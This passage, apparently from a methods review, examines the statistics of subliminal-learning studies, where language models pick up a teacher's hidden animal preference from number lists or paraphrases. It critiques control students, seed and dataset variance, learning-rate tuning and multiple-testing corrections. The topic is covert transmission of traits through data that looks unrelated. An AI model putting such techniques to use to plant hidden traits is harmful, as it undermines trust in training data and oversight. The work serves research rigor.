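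The standard error probably makes the result look too certain. The interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, as it would with hundreds of independent observations, so the calculation must have treated each text as independent. But all the texts came from three students, and whatever happened in a student's training affects all of its texts. Three students can be matched with three topics in only six ways, so the correct match would have the highest total by luck one time in six.

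A second estimate of γ for the same students used only the nine cell averages of a measure of their internal activity. It was 0.284, with a much wider interval, from 0.028 to 0.540. The training answers were also ordinary prose, which can contain traces of a topic in a way that numbers can't.

The same experimenter made another grid for the entertainment trait alone, using five versions of the model with different random starting weights. The rows were the teachers and the columns were the students. Transfer was not clearly stronger on the diagonal, where teacher and student had the same starting weights. It was mostly limited to two of the five versions, and one teacher's data worked better than the others' for all students.

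The diagonal of this grid shows whether a student learns more from a teacher with the same starting weights. γ would be zero if the trait passed equally well between every pair, so the absence of a diagonal effect is evidence against a strong advantage for matching models but does not show that transmission failed.

### Students trained in pairs

Kim and Choi's paired design is the smallest possible grid. Each pair of students starts from the same weights and gets the same set of prompts, but one student's judge prefers, say, elephants and the other's prefers tigers. For each student, they compute a preference margin

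B = log P(elephant) − log P(tiger)

and measure how much it changes over 80 training steps. Their measure of transfer is half the difference between the two changes:

S = ½ (ΔB under the elephant judge − ΔB under the tiger judge)

Suppose the margin rises by 0.30 under the elephant judge and by 0.23 under the tiger judge. Both students have moved towards elephants, and S is 0.035. The ratio of the two animals' likelihoods differs between the students by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. A report based only on the student under the elephant judge would give a change of 0.30, most of which also happened under the tiger judge.

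Writing out the four log-probability changes shows that S is exactly the γ of a two-by-two grid:

S = ½ (elephant student's gain on elephant + tiger student's gain on tiger) − ½ (elephant student's gain on tiger + tiger student's gain on elephant)

Giving both students the same starting point can also reduce the noise in their difference. If a student's result varies from run to run with standard deviation σ, and the results of paired students have correlation ρ, their difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). This is 1.41σ with no correlation and 0.45σ with a correlation of 0.9. Pairing also works for number lists if the trait student and its control use the same training seed and requests, though the gain depends on how much of the variation they share.

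A positive S doesn't show whether the elephant judge raised its student's preference for elephants, the tiger judge raised its student's preference for tigers, or both. It also doesn't show that either preference rose during training. In most of Kim and Choi's settings, both students moved in the same direction by different amounts. Kim and Choi also scored twelve animal names to check that the result was not a general shift in how likely the students were to name animals.

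They tested the objection about general change most directly by editing the reward. They split the two judges' scores into a shared part and a part that differed, then removed only the part that differed. The students still changed about as much, but the transfer disappeared.

### One control student for a hundred trait students

Sharing a control student saves a lot of computing, but it adds that student's random variation to every result. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* compares all 100 of its two-color students with a single control student, the one whose teacher loved "two colors". If that student gave "red" an unusually low probability, every red-loving teacher would appear more effective than it was.

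Another experiment in the paper suggests how large such errors could be. It used two control students whose teachers were prompted to love "three colors" and "four colors", again without naming any. The four-color student gave "red" a log-probability 2.53 nats higher than the three-color student did, making the answer about 12.5 times as likely. Each student was trained only once, so we can't tell whether the prompt or chance caused the difference. Either way, it is larger than the average effect in the two-color experiment, which was about 1.7 nats.

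Adjusting for the control reversed the sign of one result. When vermilion was added to the colors favored by a teacher that already favored red, scarlet and crimson, its student's log-probability for "red" rose by 1.48 nats. The matching control's rose by 2.53 nats, so the control-adjusted effect fell by 1.05 nats.

The two-color experiment compares 50 pairs of colors whose prompts change the model's internal activity in similar directions with 50 pairs whose prompts change it in opposed directions. One color ended above the control and the other below it in 11 of the similar pairs and 29 of the opposed pairs. These counts depend on the result from a single control student. Using a second control student could change whether many of the colors count as above or below the control.

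Comparisons between trait students are safer. Two students' scores for "red" subtract the same number, so the difference between them does not depend on the control student. The gap between "red" and "blue" within one student is still affected by the control student, whose errors for the two colors can differ.

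## Seeds, datasets and the choice of training settings

Like a control student, a trait student comes from one training run on one dataset, however many questions the experimenters ask it.

Suppose a student of an owl-loving teacher gives 10,000 answers and names the owl in 20% of them. If the answers are independent, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. The experimenters then know this student's naming rate precisely, but they know much less about how an owl-loving teacher's numbers usually affect students. Chance variation in the dataset or the training run affects all 10,000 answers at once, so a second student might have named the owl in 8% of its answers, or 35%.

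### Questions, training runs and datasets

A naming rate can vary with the wording of the question, the training seed and the dataset seed, as well as with the random sampling of answers.

Question wording is the least troublesome of these. A student may name the owl in 35% of its answers to one question and 5% to another, but trait and control students get the same 50 questions, so much of this variation cancels when we subtract their rates. The variation still matters if we want to know how the student would answer new questions. If rates differ between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over 50 wordings has a standard error of 15/√50, or 2.1 points, and repeating each question doesn't reduce it.

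The other two kinds of variation are nested, because several students can train on one dataset but each student trains on only one. Suppose the experimenters generate D datasets, train T students on each and collect N answers from each student, always with the same 50 questions. The variance of the average naming rate is

σ_D²/D + σ_T²/(DT) + σ_A²/(DTN)

Here σ_D is the standard deviation between datasets, σ_T is the standard deviation between students trained on the same dataset, and σ_A is the standard deviation of single answers, which is about 40 points when the naming rate is 20%. Collecting more answers per student reduces only the last term, training more students per dataset reduces the last two, and only adding datasets reduces all three.

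In the invented example below, σ_D is 10 points and σ_T is 4 points. Every design uses 10,000 answers in total.

| Design | Students | Answers per student | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset, one training seed | 1 | 10,000 | 10.8 points |
| One dataset, five training seeds | 5 | 2,000 | 10.2 points |
| Five datasets, one training seed each | 5 | 2,000 | 4.8 points |
| Five datasets, five training seeds each | 25 | 400 | 4.6 points |

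Training five students, each on its own dataset, cuts the error by more than half, while training all five on the same dataset takes as many runs and barely reduces it. Training another 20 students on the same five datasets reduces the error almost no further.

Using one dataset and five training seeds also makes the error look smaller than it is. The five students' rates would typically have a standard deviation of about 4 points, which gives an estimated standard error of 1.8 points, but the true standard error is 10.2 points. A 95% confidence interval calculated from those five students would contain the true average only about 36% of the time.

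Training students with several seeds is enough to show that one particular file of 10,000 number lists makes them name the owl. Most papers on subliminal learning make the broader claim that numbers from an owl-loving teacher have this effect. For that claim, the unit of replication is the dataset, so five students trained on one file count as one replication.

### How much the dataset matters

Nief and colleagues checked which seed matters more in Qwen2.5-7B. They report that the dataset seed explains most of the variance in the effect and the training seed much less. Because they usually drew a new dataset for every run, the spread between their runs includes both kinds of variation, and nobody has to estimate them separately. (Their error bands are still slightly too narrow. They extend 1.96 standard errors each way, which suits large samples. With six runs the right multiple is 2.57,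 and their bands would contain the true average about 89% of the time rather than 95%.)

The dataset may matter so much because only a small part of it carries the trait. Earlier work that Nief and colleagues cite traces the effect to a few positions in the number lists, where teachers with different favorites would write different numbers. One set of 10,000 lists may contain more of these positions than another by chance. If this explanation is right, larger datasets should differ less from one another.

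The problem in the invented example can also arise in the design that van der Weijden and colleagues used, with one dataset per trait and five training seeds. As they explain in their appendix, their 95% intervals cover only the variation between the five students.

Nief and colleagues' finding gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because both groups used Qwen2.5-7B with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. If the dataset seed explains at least half of the variance, σ_D is at least as large as σ_T. The true standard error for one dataset and five students is then at least √6 (about 2.4) times the standard error calculated from the five students. An interval labeled 95% would contain the average over datasets at most 68% of the time.

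This doesn't cast doubt on an effect as large as the one for Donald Trump, but it matters more for the falls for the elephant, the dog and the tiger. Yanagisawa and colleagues found the falls for the elephant and the dog with their own datasets, which is better evidence than five more training seeds would have been. The evidence for the tiger's fall still comes from one dataset.

Conclusions that hold across many animals are safer than conclusions about one, since each animal has its own dataset. When van der Weijden and colleagues limited the teacher to two-digit or one-digit numbers, the effect grew as the numbers got shorter for every animal except the panda, though they had expected it to weaken. Luck in a single trait dataset couldn't produce such a regular pattern, but luck in a control dataset could shift the results for several animals at once.

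The original study fell between these designs. According to Tang and colleagues, each training seed used a different sample of 10,000 lists from the same larger pool. If about 27,000 lists pass the filter, two random samples of 10,000 share about 37% of their lists. Assuming each list contributes separately to the effect, the spread between students trained on these samples would reflect about 63% of the variance between datasets. The error bars in the original study and in van der Weijden and colleagues' reproduction therefore measure different things, even where the plots look alike.

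Laboratories can also share a dataset. Blank and colleagues released 10,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher, and Feng and colleagues used them in some of their experiments. If two groups find the same effect with the same file, they have confirmed that the training procedure works, but they haven't tested a second dataset. Feng and colleagues repeated one of their experiments on fresh data because, they note, the file's creators had sampled the replies with shared random seeds. They reached similar conclusions.

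### The dispute over LoRA rank

Experimenters also choose the training settings, and different choices have led to opposite conclusions. Nief and colleagues trained students at LoRA ranks up to 512 and by full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. They used a learning rate of 0.0002 throughout; this number sets how far each update moves the weights. The effect was strongest at middle ranks, weak or absent at low and high ones, and absent under full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is a "LoRA artifact".

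The rank at which the effect peaked was not very stable. The paper's text reports the strongest effect for the eagle at rank 64, but in one of its tables, students trained and tested with the default Qwen prompt named the eagle 35.3% of the time at rank 64 and 71.9% at rank 128.

Using the same learning rate for every rank gives higher-rank students a faster start. These studies set α equal to r, so the LoRA addition is BA, a sum of r pieces that each combine one column of B with one row of A. B starts at zero, and the first step of AdamW, the usual optimizer, moves each entry of B by about the learning rate, whatever the rank. For a single training example, all r pieces change a layer's output in the same direction, so the first step changes the output by an amount roughly proportional to r. A rank-256 student therefore starts about 256 times as fast as a rank-1 student. The gap shrinks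 after that, but a low-rank student still needs a higher learning rate to get equally far in the same number of steps.

Feng and colleagues tried several learning rates at each rank. With the shared rate of 0.0002 and the 10,000 released cat lists, they also got the inverted U, and students at the lowest ranks hardly changed. When they gave each rank its own best learning rate, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as the rank rose. On 25,800 lists, students named the cat 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% under full fine-tuning. The rising half of the inverted U therefore came from the shared learning rate.

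The decline at higher ranks depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 lists, students at rank 32 and above barely acquired the preference for cats. With 500,000 lists, the effect was strong and nearly equal at every rank tested, and full fine-tuning also passed on the preference. Even after 40 passes through the 10,000 lists, students at the higher ranks showed a weaker preference than after two passes through 25,800 different lists.

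The claim that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA is therefore wrong, and the full fine-tuning of Pythia-160M by Tang and colleagues also contradicts it. However, high-rank and fully fine-tuned students acquire little with around 10,000 lists and ordinary settings. Feng and colleagues found an exception when they added a penalty that pulls the LoRA weights towards zero during training. In one set of results, students at rank 128 went from naming the cat 0% of the time to about 80%, still with 10,000 lists.

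A similar dispute concerns the optimizer. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not pass on the trait and argued that an adaptive optimizer, such as AdamW, is necessary. Nief and colleagues found that it worked about as well as AdamW. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, plain gradient descent worked with 100,000 different lists and a learning rate of 3, which is 15,000 times the usual rate for AdamW. It failed with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps, although AdamW succeeded. It is unclear why Nief and colleagues needed less data, but a failure at one learning rate and one dataset size is weak evidence that a method can't transmit a trait.

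### The best of several runs

Feng and colleagues report each rank at the learning rate that gave the strongest trait, after removing students that no longer wrote proper prose. This is a reasonable way to test whether training at a given rank can transmit the trait at all, but it overestimates the effect a repeat would show, because the best result usually reflects chance as well as a well-tuned learning rate.

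If k runs have the same true average and vary independently with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ, the best of them will on average lie this far above the true average:

| Number of runs, k | Expected excess of the best run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

Suppose the teacher's preference has no effect and students' naming rates vary by 3 points from run to run. The best of ten trait students will then be about 4.6 points above the true average. If the experimenters compare it with a single control student, the trait student will come out ahead 10 times in 11, because any of the eleven students is equally likely to have the highest rate. If they also train ten control students and take the best, each side wins half the time and the expected difference is zero. (When all the runs share a dataset, they also share its luck, so σ should include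 only the variation between runs on that dataset.)

Control students need the same learning-rate search as trait students. A higher learning rate can move any student further from the base model, so a control student trained at the default rate may drift less than one trained at the rate chosen for the trait student.

Feng and colleagues compare their number-trained students with the untrained model. No plausible drift could explain a naming rate of 87%, but drift is harder to rule out for one of their smaller results. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. It named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterward. Drift is a particular risk when the teacher and student are different models, so a Llama student trained on an unmodified Qwen model's numbers would have been a useful comparison.

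The simplest way to avoid overestimating an effect because of a lucky run is to choose the setting with one set of runs and measure the effect with new ones, preferably on a new dataset. Feng and colleagues partly did this in their experiments with penalties. For each rank and penalty, they tried six combinations of learning rate and penalty strength, then trained two more students with the best combination. However, they averaged all three students, including the one that had won the search. If the six combinations were equally good, the winner's result would be about 1.27σ too high and the average of the three about 0.42σ too high. This bias is small compared with an effect of nearly 80 points, but it could account for all of a small effect.

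Another remedy is to choose the learning rate by a measure that doesn't involve the trait. Feng and colleagues also did this, using how well each student predicted held-out number lists from the teacher. For the cat and the dolphin, transfer still fell as rank rose, so choosing the learning rate that gave the strongest trait did not create that pattern. For the owl and the dog, the learning rates that gave the best predictions were too low for much transfer at any rank. Each of these results comes from one training seed.

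Two laboratories could both tune the learning rate for an owl experiment and reach opposite conclusions if they tuned it for different goals. A developer would normally tune for good predictions, and would probably see little transfer of the owl or dog preference. Someone who wanted to pass on the preference would tune for the trait and see a lot of transfer.

### Students that beat every control

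Tang and colleagues wanted to know whether a preference can pass between models that differ in their initial weights or in the order of their pretraining data. They expected this to work only in some settings, so averaging over all settings could hide the effect, while reporting only the best student would make false positives more likely.

They trained a large number of students and counted the high scores. For each pair of teacher and student models they used ten fine-tuned teachers and 30 or 56 combinations of training settings. With every combination they trained one student per teacher and one matched control student on the untuned model's numbers. The test then works as follows:

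1. For each pair of models, find the highest probability that any control student gives the target animal under any settings.
2. Count the trait students above that value. Tang and colleagues call these exceedances.
3. Within each combination of settings, pick one of the eleven students at random and relabel it as the control.
4. Find the new highest control, count again, and repeat the shuffling 20,000 times.

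The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a count at least as high as the real one, after adding one to both the number of such shuffles and the total. With 20,000 shuffles, it can't be lower than 1/20,001, or about 0.00005. Each shuffle stays within one combination of settings, so a setting that raises the animal's probability in every student doesn't count as transmission.

A trait student has to beat the best of 30 or 56 controls, so the controls are also searched in full for their best result. With 300 trait students and 30 controls, chance alone would put about ten trait students (300/31, or roughly 3%) above the highest control.

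The table gives the results for Pythia-160M and its variants, pooled over the dog, cat, lion and pig. The last column gives the gain over the control with the same settings, only for students above every control.

| Teacher and student | Trait students | Above every control | Upper limit from shuffling (95th percentile) | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 6,000 | 5,806 (97%) | 258 | 35.3 points |
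| Same initial weights, different data order | 12,120 | 5,730 (47%) | 383 | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 6,000 | 957 (16%) | 264 | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 26,879 | 5,010 (19%) | 586 | 0.8 points |

All four rows have the lowest possible p-value. When teacher and student are the same model, almost any settings work and the effect is large. When both the initial weights and the data order differ, the count is still more than eight times the upper limit from shuffling. However, most of these students don't beat the highest control, and those that do typically gain less than one point.

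The median gain of 0.8 points for that last group covers only the 19% of students that beat every control, so it isn't the typical effect for the whole group. It also combines animals with very different results. For the dog, 14% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 5.6 points and a maximum of 61.1. For the pig, 22% did, with a median gain of only 0.4 points. A large share of students beating every control therefore doesn't mean a large effect. One single-animal result is also not significant at the 0.05 level. With different initial weights and the same data order, 98 of 1,800 lion students beat every control, which gives a p-value of 0.057.

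The p-values in the table probably overstate the evidence, again because of the datasets. Tang and colleagues drew one sample of 10,000 lists per teacher and used it for all of that teacher's students. The control students of a given teacher model also seem to share one sample. If that sample happened to make "dog" less likely, it could do so under all 56 combinations of settings, but the test shuffles each combination separately, as if the 56 results were independent.

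A stricter test would move the control label from one whole dataset to another. A single pair of models has eleven datasets for each animal, ten from fine-tuned teachers and one from the untuned model, so the lowest possible p-value would be 1/11, or 0.09. Pooling several teacher models would lower that limit, but chance differences between datasets could also produce high counts more easily than the published test allows for. An effect of 35 points would survive this, but the stricter test would be worth running for gains of less than a point. These gains could also come from something other than the animal, such as the shorter lists that the fine-tuned teachers write.

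Tang and colleagues do use a larger unit, the pair of models rather than the student, when they compare one group of pairs with another. In OLMo models with about a billion weights, the effect was 8.3 points larger when teacher and student were the same model than when they had different initial weights but the same pretraining text. Each group had 1,050 students from only three pairs of models. The two-sided p-value was 0.10 (2/20), the lowest possible with six pairs however many students are trained, because there are only 20 ways to divide six pairs into two groups of three.

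## Testing many animals at once

Most replications test several animals, and each one adds another chance of a false positive. When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level still gives a significant result 5% of the time. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Yanagisawa and colleagues' number experiments covered 60 combinations of model and animal. If there were no real effects, 60 independent tests at the 5% significance level would have a 95% chance of producing at least one significant result, and would produce about three on average.

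### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests m. With ten animals and α = 0.05, an animal passes only if its p-value is at most 0.005. This keeps the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive across all the tests, at or below α. If m₀ of the animals have no real effect, each of those has at most an α/m chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most m₀α/m, which is never more than α. The tests don't have to be independent for this to hold, which is useful here because all the animals in a study often share the same control students.

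Holm's procedure limits the same error and never passes fewer animals. The experimenters sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the kth with

α / (m − k + 1)

Testing starts with the animal that has the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that fails, and all later animals fail too. For ten animals the thresholds are 0.005, 0.0056, 0.0063 and so on, up to 0.05. Although the thresholds get looser, the stopping rule keeps the chance of any false positive at most α. Suppose m₀ of the m animals have no effect. If the first false positive comes at position k, the k − 1 animals before it all have real effects, so m₀ is at most m − k + 1, and the false positive's p-value is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ animals has a p-value that low is at most α.

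The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits something weaker, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the animals that pass. The experimenters find the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most

kα / m

and pass that animal and every animal with a smaller p-value. For ten animals the thresholds rise in steps of 0.005. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence. It divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 2.9 for ten tests.

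Researchers can also use the two procedures together. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of how people label pairs of sentences, bases its conclusions on Holm and uses Benjamini–Hochberg only to check whether those conclusions depend on Holm's stricter correction.

Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects easier to miss. Suppose an effect is large enough that a single test at the 5% level would detect it 80% of the time. At the Bonferroni threshold for ten animals, the same test would detect it only about 50% of the time. Getting back to 80% would take about 70% more students, if differences between students are the main source of noise.

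### Five animals and paraphrased sentences

Gisler and colleagues report a p-value for every animal they tested, so readers can apply the corrections themselves. Their teachers and students were copies of GPT-4.1 nano, and the teachers paraphrased sentences instead of continuing number lists. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as "The software update greatly improved system performance." A teacher with a preference for one animal and an unmodified teacher each paraphrased every sentence 15 or 16 times.

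GPT-4o-mini then scored how faithful each paraphrase was, from 0 to 1, and the team kept only those above 0.95. They also removed paraphrases that contained words associated with the animal, such as "pack", "howl" and "moon" for the wolf. Each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases for ten passes and then answered each of the usual 50 questions 200 times.

For each question, Gisler and colleagues subtracted the control student's naming rate from the trait student's. They then used a paired t-test to check whether the average of the 50 differences differed from zero. The rates below are in percent and the effects in percentage points.

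| Animal | Base model | Control student | Trait student | Transmission effect | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 | +19.1 | 12.3 to 25.9 | <0.001 |
| Eagle | 13.6 | 18.9 | 30.1 | +11.1 | 5.4 to 16.9 | <0.001 |
| Elephant | 6.0 | 8.8 | 11.4 | +2.6 | 1.0 to 4.3 | 0.002 |
| Wolf | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | +2.1 | 0.3 to 4.0 | 0.026 |
| Owl | 12.9 | 13.4 | 16.9 | +3.6 | −1.1 to 8.2 | 0.131 |

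The owl's estimated effect is larger than the elephant's or the wolf's, but it varied much more from question to question. Its interval includes both zero and 8 points, so the test doesn't show that the owl had no effect.

Gisler and colleagues mention no correction for testing five animals, so the next table is a new calculation from their published p-values. It gives the threshold for each animal, in bold if the animal passes.

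| Animal | p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | <0.001 | **0.01** | **0.01** | **0.01** |
| Eagle | <0.001 | **0.01** | **0.0125** | **0.02** |
| Elephant | 0.002 | **0.01** | **0.0167** | **0.03** |
| Wolf | 0.026 | 0.01 | 0.025 | **0.04** |
| Owl | 0.131 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The dolphin, the eagle and the elephant survive all three corrections. The wolf fails Holm by 0.001 and passes Benjamini–Hochberg.

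The wolf's result also depends on which other animals are in the family. Without the owl, the wolf would have been last of four, with a Holm threshold of 0.05, and would have passed. For an earlier draft, Gisler and colleagues also tested the dog and the fly, using a different paraphrasing instruction, and found effects of 0.3 and 0.1 points, with p-values of 0.774 and 0.607. Adding these two to the original five animals lowers the wolf's Holm threshold to 0.0125 and its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold to 0.0286, which it still barely meets. The three animals with smaller p-values pass all three corrections either way.

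### What the paraphrase p-values leave out

The main weakness of these p-values, which no correction can fix, is that they account for random variation among the 50 questions but not between datasets or training runs. Gisler and colleagues don't mention training more than one student per condition, so their test shows only whether two particular students would differ on similar questions.

We can calculate how much of that variation each result could tolerate. Let s be the standard error from the questions, and suppose that trait and control students each vary with standard deviation σ from run to run. The standard error of their difference is then

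√(s² + 2σ²)

For the elephant, s is about 0.84 points. If σ were more than about 0.7 points, the effect of 2.6 points would no longer be significant at 5%, even without a correction. The limit on σ is about 0.4 points for the wolf, 3.4 for the eagle and 6.4 for the dolphin.

The elephant's control student named the elephant 2.8 points more often than the base model did (p < 0.001), a slightly larger change than the transmission effect. Eagles drifted by 5.3 points (p = 0.002). If training on paraphrases from a teacher with no trait can shift how often a student names the elephant by 2.8 points, I wouldn't be surprised if two control students differed by 2.6.

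Subtracting the control student's rate removes side effects that every run shares, but a single pair of students can't show how much of the drift is shared.

The results for the dolphin and the eagle are more reliable because a second experiment supports each. In these second experiments, the teachers paraphrased 1,000 sentences that disparaged their favorite animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." A dolphin-loving teacher's student still named the dolphin 18.1 points more often than the control student did, and the difference for the eagle was 12.8 points. Both effects were close to those in the first experiment, although the sentences, paraphrases and students were all new.

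A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rejected only 1–2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. The team read the rejected paraphrases and found that seven from the dolphin-loving teacher and two from the eagle-loving teacher softened or reversed the criticism. These are probably too few to explain gains of this size.

Training on text about an animal might make a student name it more often, whatever the teacher's preference. The second experiment tests this with control students trained on an unmodified teacher's paraphrases of the same hostile sentences. The rate of naming dolphins rose from 31.8% in the base model to 34.4% (p = 0.127), and the rate for eagles fell from 14.0% to 13.5% (p = 0.772). Frequent mentions therefore don't explain the effects of 18.1 and 12.8 points. They could still have a small effect, since the 95% interval for the drift for dolphins, calculated from the p-value,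 runs from about −1 to +6 points.

The eagle's two control students ended 5.4 points apart, at 18.9% and 13.5%. They had trained on different sentences, and training on criticism of eagles may have lowered the second student's result. But if the gap came mostly from ordinary variation between runs, the uncertainty about the eagle's effect in either experiment alone would be much larger than the published interval.

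### Ten animals as ten replications

Van der Weijden and colleagues tested ten animals: dog, dragon, dragonfly, eagle, elephant, lion, panda, phoenix, tiger and wolf. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B, and compared five trait students per animal with five control students.

They also ran the experiment with chess moves instead of number lists. The teacher continued real openings in standard notation, and the filter checked the notation but not whether the moves were legal. Ten animals, three models and two tasks make 60 comparisons, not counting the actors and politicians they also tested.

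With number lists, Van der Weijden and colleagues' Qwen results broadly matched the original study's. Compared with the original, the effects for the eagle, the panda and the phoenix were slightly larger, and the dragon started from a higher rate and gained more percentage points. The rates for the elephant, the dog and the tiger fell relative to the control students. The researchers plot the results for single animals but give no p-values, so nobody can apply the Holm correction to their ten animals in the same way.

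Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen. Ministral showed almost none for any trait or task, and its share of valid answers stayed the same. All three models used the same training settings, so Ministral might still show an effect with a different learning rate or more data.

Van der Weijden and colleagues follow the original study in not correcting for multiple comparisons. They say that nobody should read the interval for one animal as a separate significance test. They claim that transmission occurs broadly, and they count each animal, actor or politician as one replication of that claim.

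This is a good reason not to correct a test of the average effect. If the experimenters average the ten effects and test once whether the average is zero, they have made only one comparison. But such a test can be surprisingly weak. Yanagisawa and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B show why, using the twelve transmission effects from their number experiments:

- The average effect is 9.0 points.
- The standard deviation between animals is 16.1 points, which gives a standard error of 16.1/√12, or 4.7 points.
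- With eleven degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 19.3 points, and p is about 0.08.

So the average is not significantly different from zero, even though the panda gained 42 points. Four animals gained 116 points between them, and the other eight lost a total of 8. An average of 9 points describes hardly any of these animals. (Yanagisawa and colleagues' summary table gives the average raw shift for this model as 9.1 ± 4.7 and describes the margin as a 95% confidence interval. It is actually the standard error. The interval is more than twice as wide.)

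An average effect above zero also wouldn't mean that most animals rise. In van der Weijden and colleagues' Qwen students, at most seven of the ten animals rose. If each animal were equally likely to rise or fall, seven or more would rise 17% of the time. The evidence for transmission comes from the size of the increases rather than the number of animals that rose.

The argument doesn't support claims about individual animals, such as "the elephant falls" or "the panda rises", because each can be wrong even if the average is right. Van der Weijden and colleagues discuss the elephant, the dog and the tiger because those three fell, so a correction has to account for the search across all the animals. By their own rule, a single animal's interval cannot establish that the animal fell.

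A second study can test such a claim without correcting for the first study's search. The two studies tested six of the same animals in Qwen2.5-7B: dog, dragon, eagle, elephant, panda and wolf. Van der Weijden and colleagues single out the dog and the elephant as having fallen, and these two also have the lowest effects of the six in Yanagisawa and colleagues' data. If the two sets of results were unrelated, the same two animals would come last 1 time in 15. This match is suggestive, but the evidence would be stronger if someone had named the two animals in advance and trained new students to test only them.

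The result for a particular animal may also depend on the model and the settings. The dolphin had the largest effect in Gisler and colleagues' experiment, but Nief and colleagues found no effect for it in Qwen2.5-7B at any LoRA rank. Because the effect depends on the rank, experimenters who report each animal at its best rank have to correct for the number of ranks as well as the number of animals. Ten animals at eight ranks make 80 tests, with a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0006.

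### Which tests belong together

Changing the family can often change whether a result passes. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of tests for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), applies the Holm correction to several groupings of its own tests. One result failed when the family included every comparison in the paper, but passed in a narrower family with one main test per model for each of the two problems under study. The paper adopts the narrower family, arguing that a correction should cover separate claims and shouldn't penalize a claim for being replicated.

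This principle supports van der Weijden and colleagues as long as they claim only that transmission occurs. If someone claims an effect for the elephant in particular, the tests of the other nine animals are not replications of that claim, and the family of tests includes all ten animals.

Choosing a family of tests after seeing the p-values is risky, and a fixed rule leaves less room for it. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models that edit program code, puts all the named comparisons for one experiment and one outcome in a family. This gives families of 5, 10 and 15 tests in one group of experiments. For number lists, a similar rule would put all the animals tested with the same model and task in one family.

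### The limit set by few students

With only a few students per animal, even a huge effect may not be significant after correcting for the number of animals tested. For example, an exact permutation test might compare three trait students with three control students. If the teacher's favorite animal made no difference, all 20 ways of dividing the six students into two groups of three would be equally likely. So even if every trait student names the animal more often than every control student, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Having only six pairs of models limits how low the p-value can go in Tang and colleagues' study in the same way.

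| Students per group | Ways to divide them | Smallest two-sided p | Most animals for which Bonferroni can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 | 6 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 | 23 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.00058 | 85 |

Yanagisawa and colleagues trained three students per setting, so the p-value from this test can't be lower than 0.1. That limit applies to the panda's rise from 17% in control students to 59% in trait students, and a rise from 17.0% to 17.1% would also get 0.1 if the groups didn't overlap. Van der Weijden and colleagues compared five students with five, which makes the lowest possible p-value 0.0079. This is still above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for ten animals. Holm's method uses the same threshold for the animal with the lowest p-value, so no animal could pass that either. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, an animal at 0.0079 can pass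 if at least one other animal has the same p-value, because the threshold for the second-lowest p-value is 0.01.

A t-test can give much lower p-values with the same students. If the panda's rate varied by 3 points between students in both groups, a gap of 42 points would have a p-value below 0.0001. But the t-test assumes that results are normally distributed across students, and three students are too few to check this. The assumption sometimes fails badly. For example, only one of the three students of Amjith and colleagues' cat-hating teacher often named the cat as the animal it hates.

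I would trust the t-test's general conclusion for the panda, since it's hard to imagine a distribution that would produce a 42-point gap by chance three times. The conclusion about an effect of one or two points may depend entirely on the assumed distribution.

When all the animals share the same control students, adding controls gets around the limit with little extra training. With five trait students per animal and six control students instead of five, there are 462 ways to divide the eleven, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/462, or 0.0043. That is low enough for an animal to pass Bonferroni in a study of ten. With three trait students per animal, twelve shared control students would be enough. Ten animals would then take 42 training runs, compared with 55 for five trait students each and five shared control students.

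These counts assume that each student has its own dataset. If all the trait students share one dataset and all the control students share another, the comparison is one dataset against one dataset, and a permutation test can't detect anything.

### Studies that do correct

Replications with number lists seldom correct for the number of animals they test. Kim and Choi do, but their students learn from a judge model's scores instead of a teacher's numbers. They crossed two student models, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals. They dropped two of the 48 combinations because too little of the students' text followed the required format.

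For each of the other 46 animals, they trained 8 to 28 pairs of students and used a sign-flip test. If the judge's animal makes no difference, swapping the two judges' labels only changes the sign of a pair's result, so every pattern of signs is equally likely. With eight pairs there are 2⁸ = 256 patterns, and the smallest two-sided p-value is again 0.0078, while with 16 pairs it is about 0.00003.

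The number of positive results depends on the correction:

| Criterion | Combinations with transfer in the judge's direction |
|---|---|
| One-sided p < 0.05, no correction | 22 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 18 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% | 17 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 10% | 10 |

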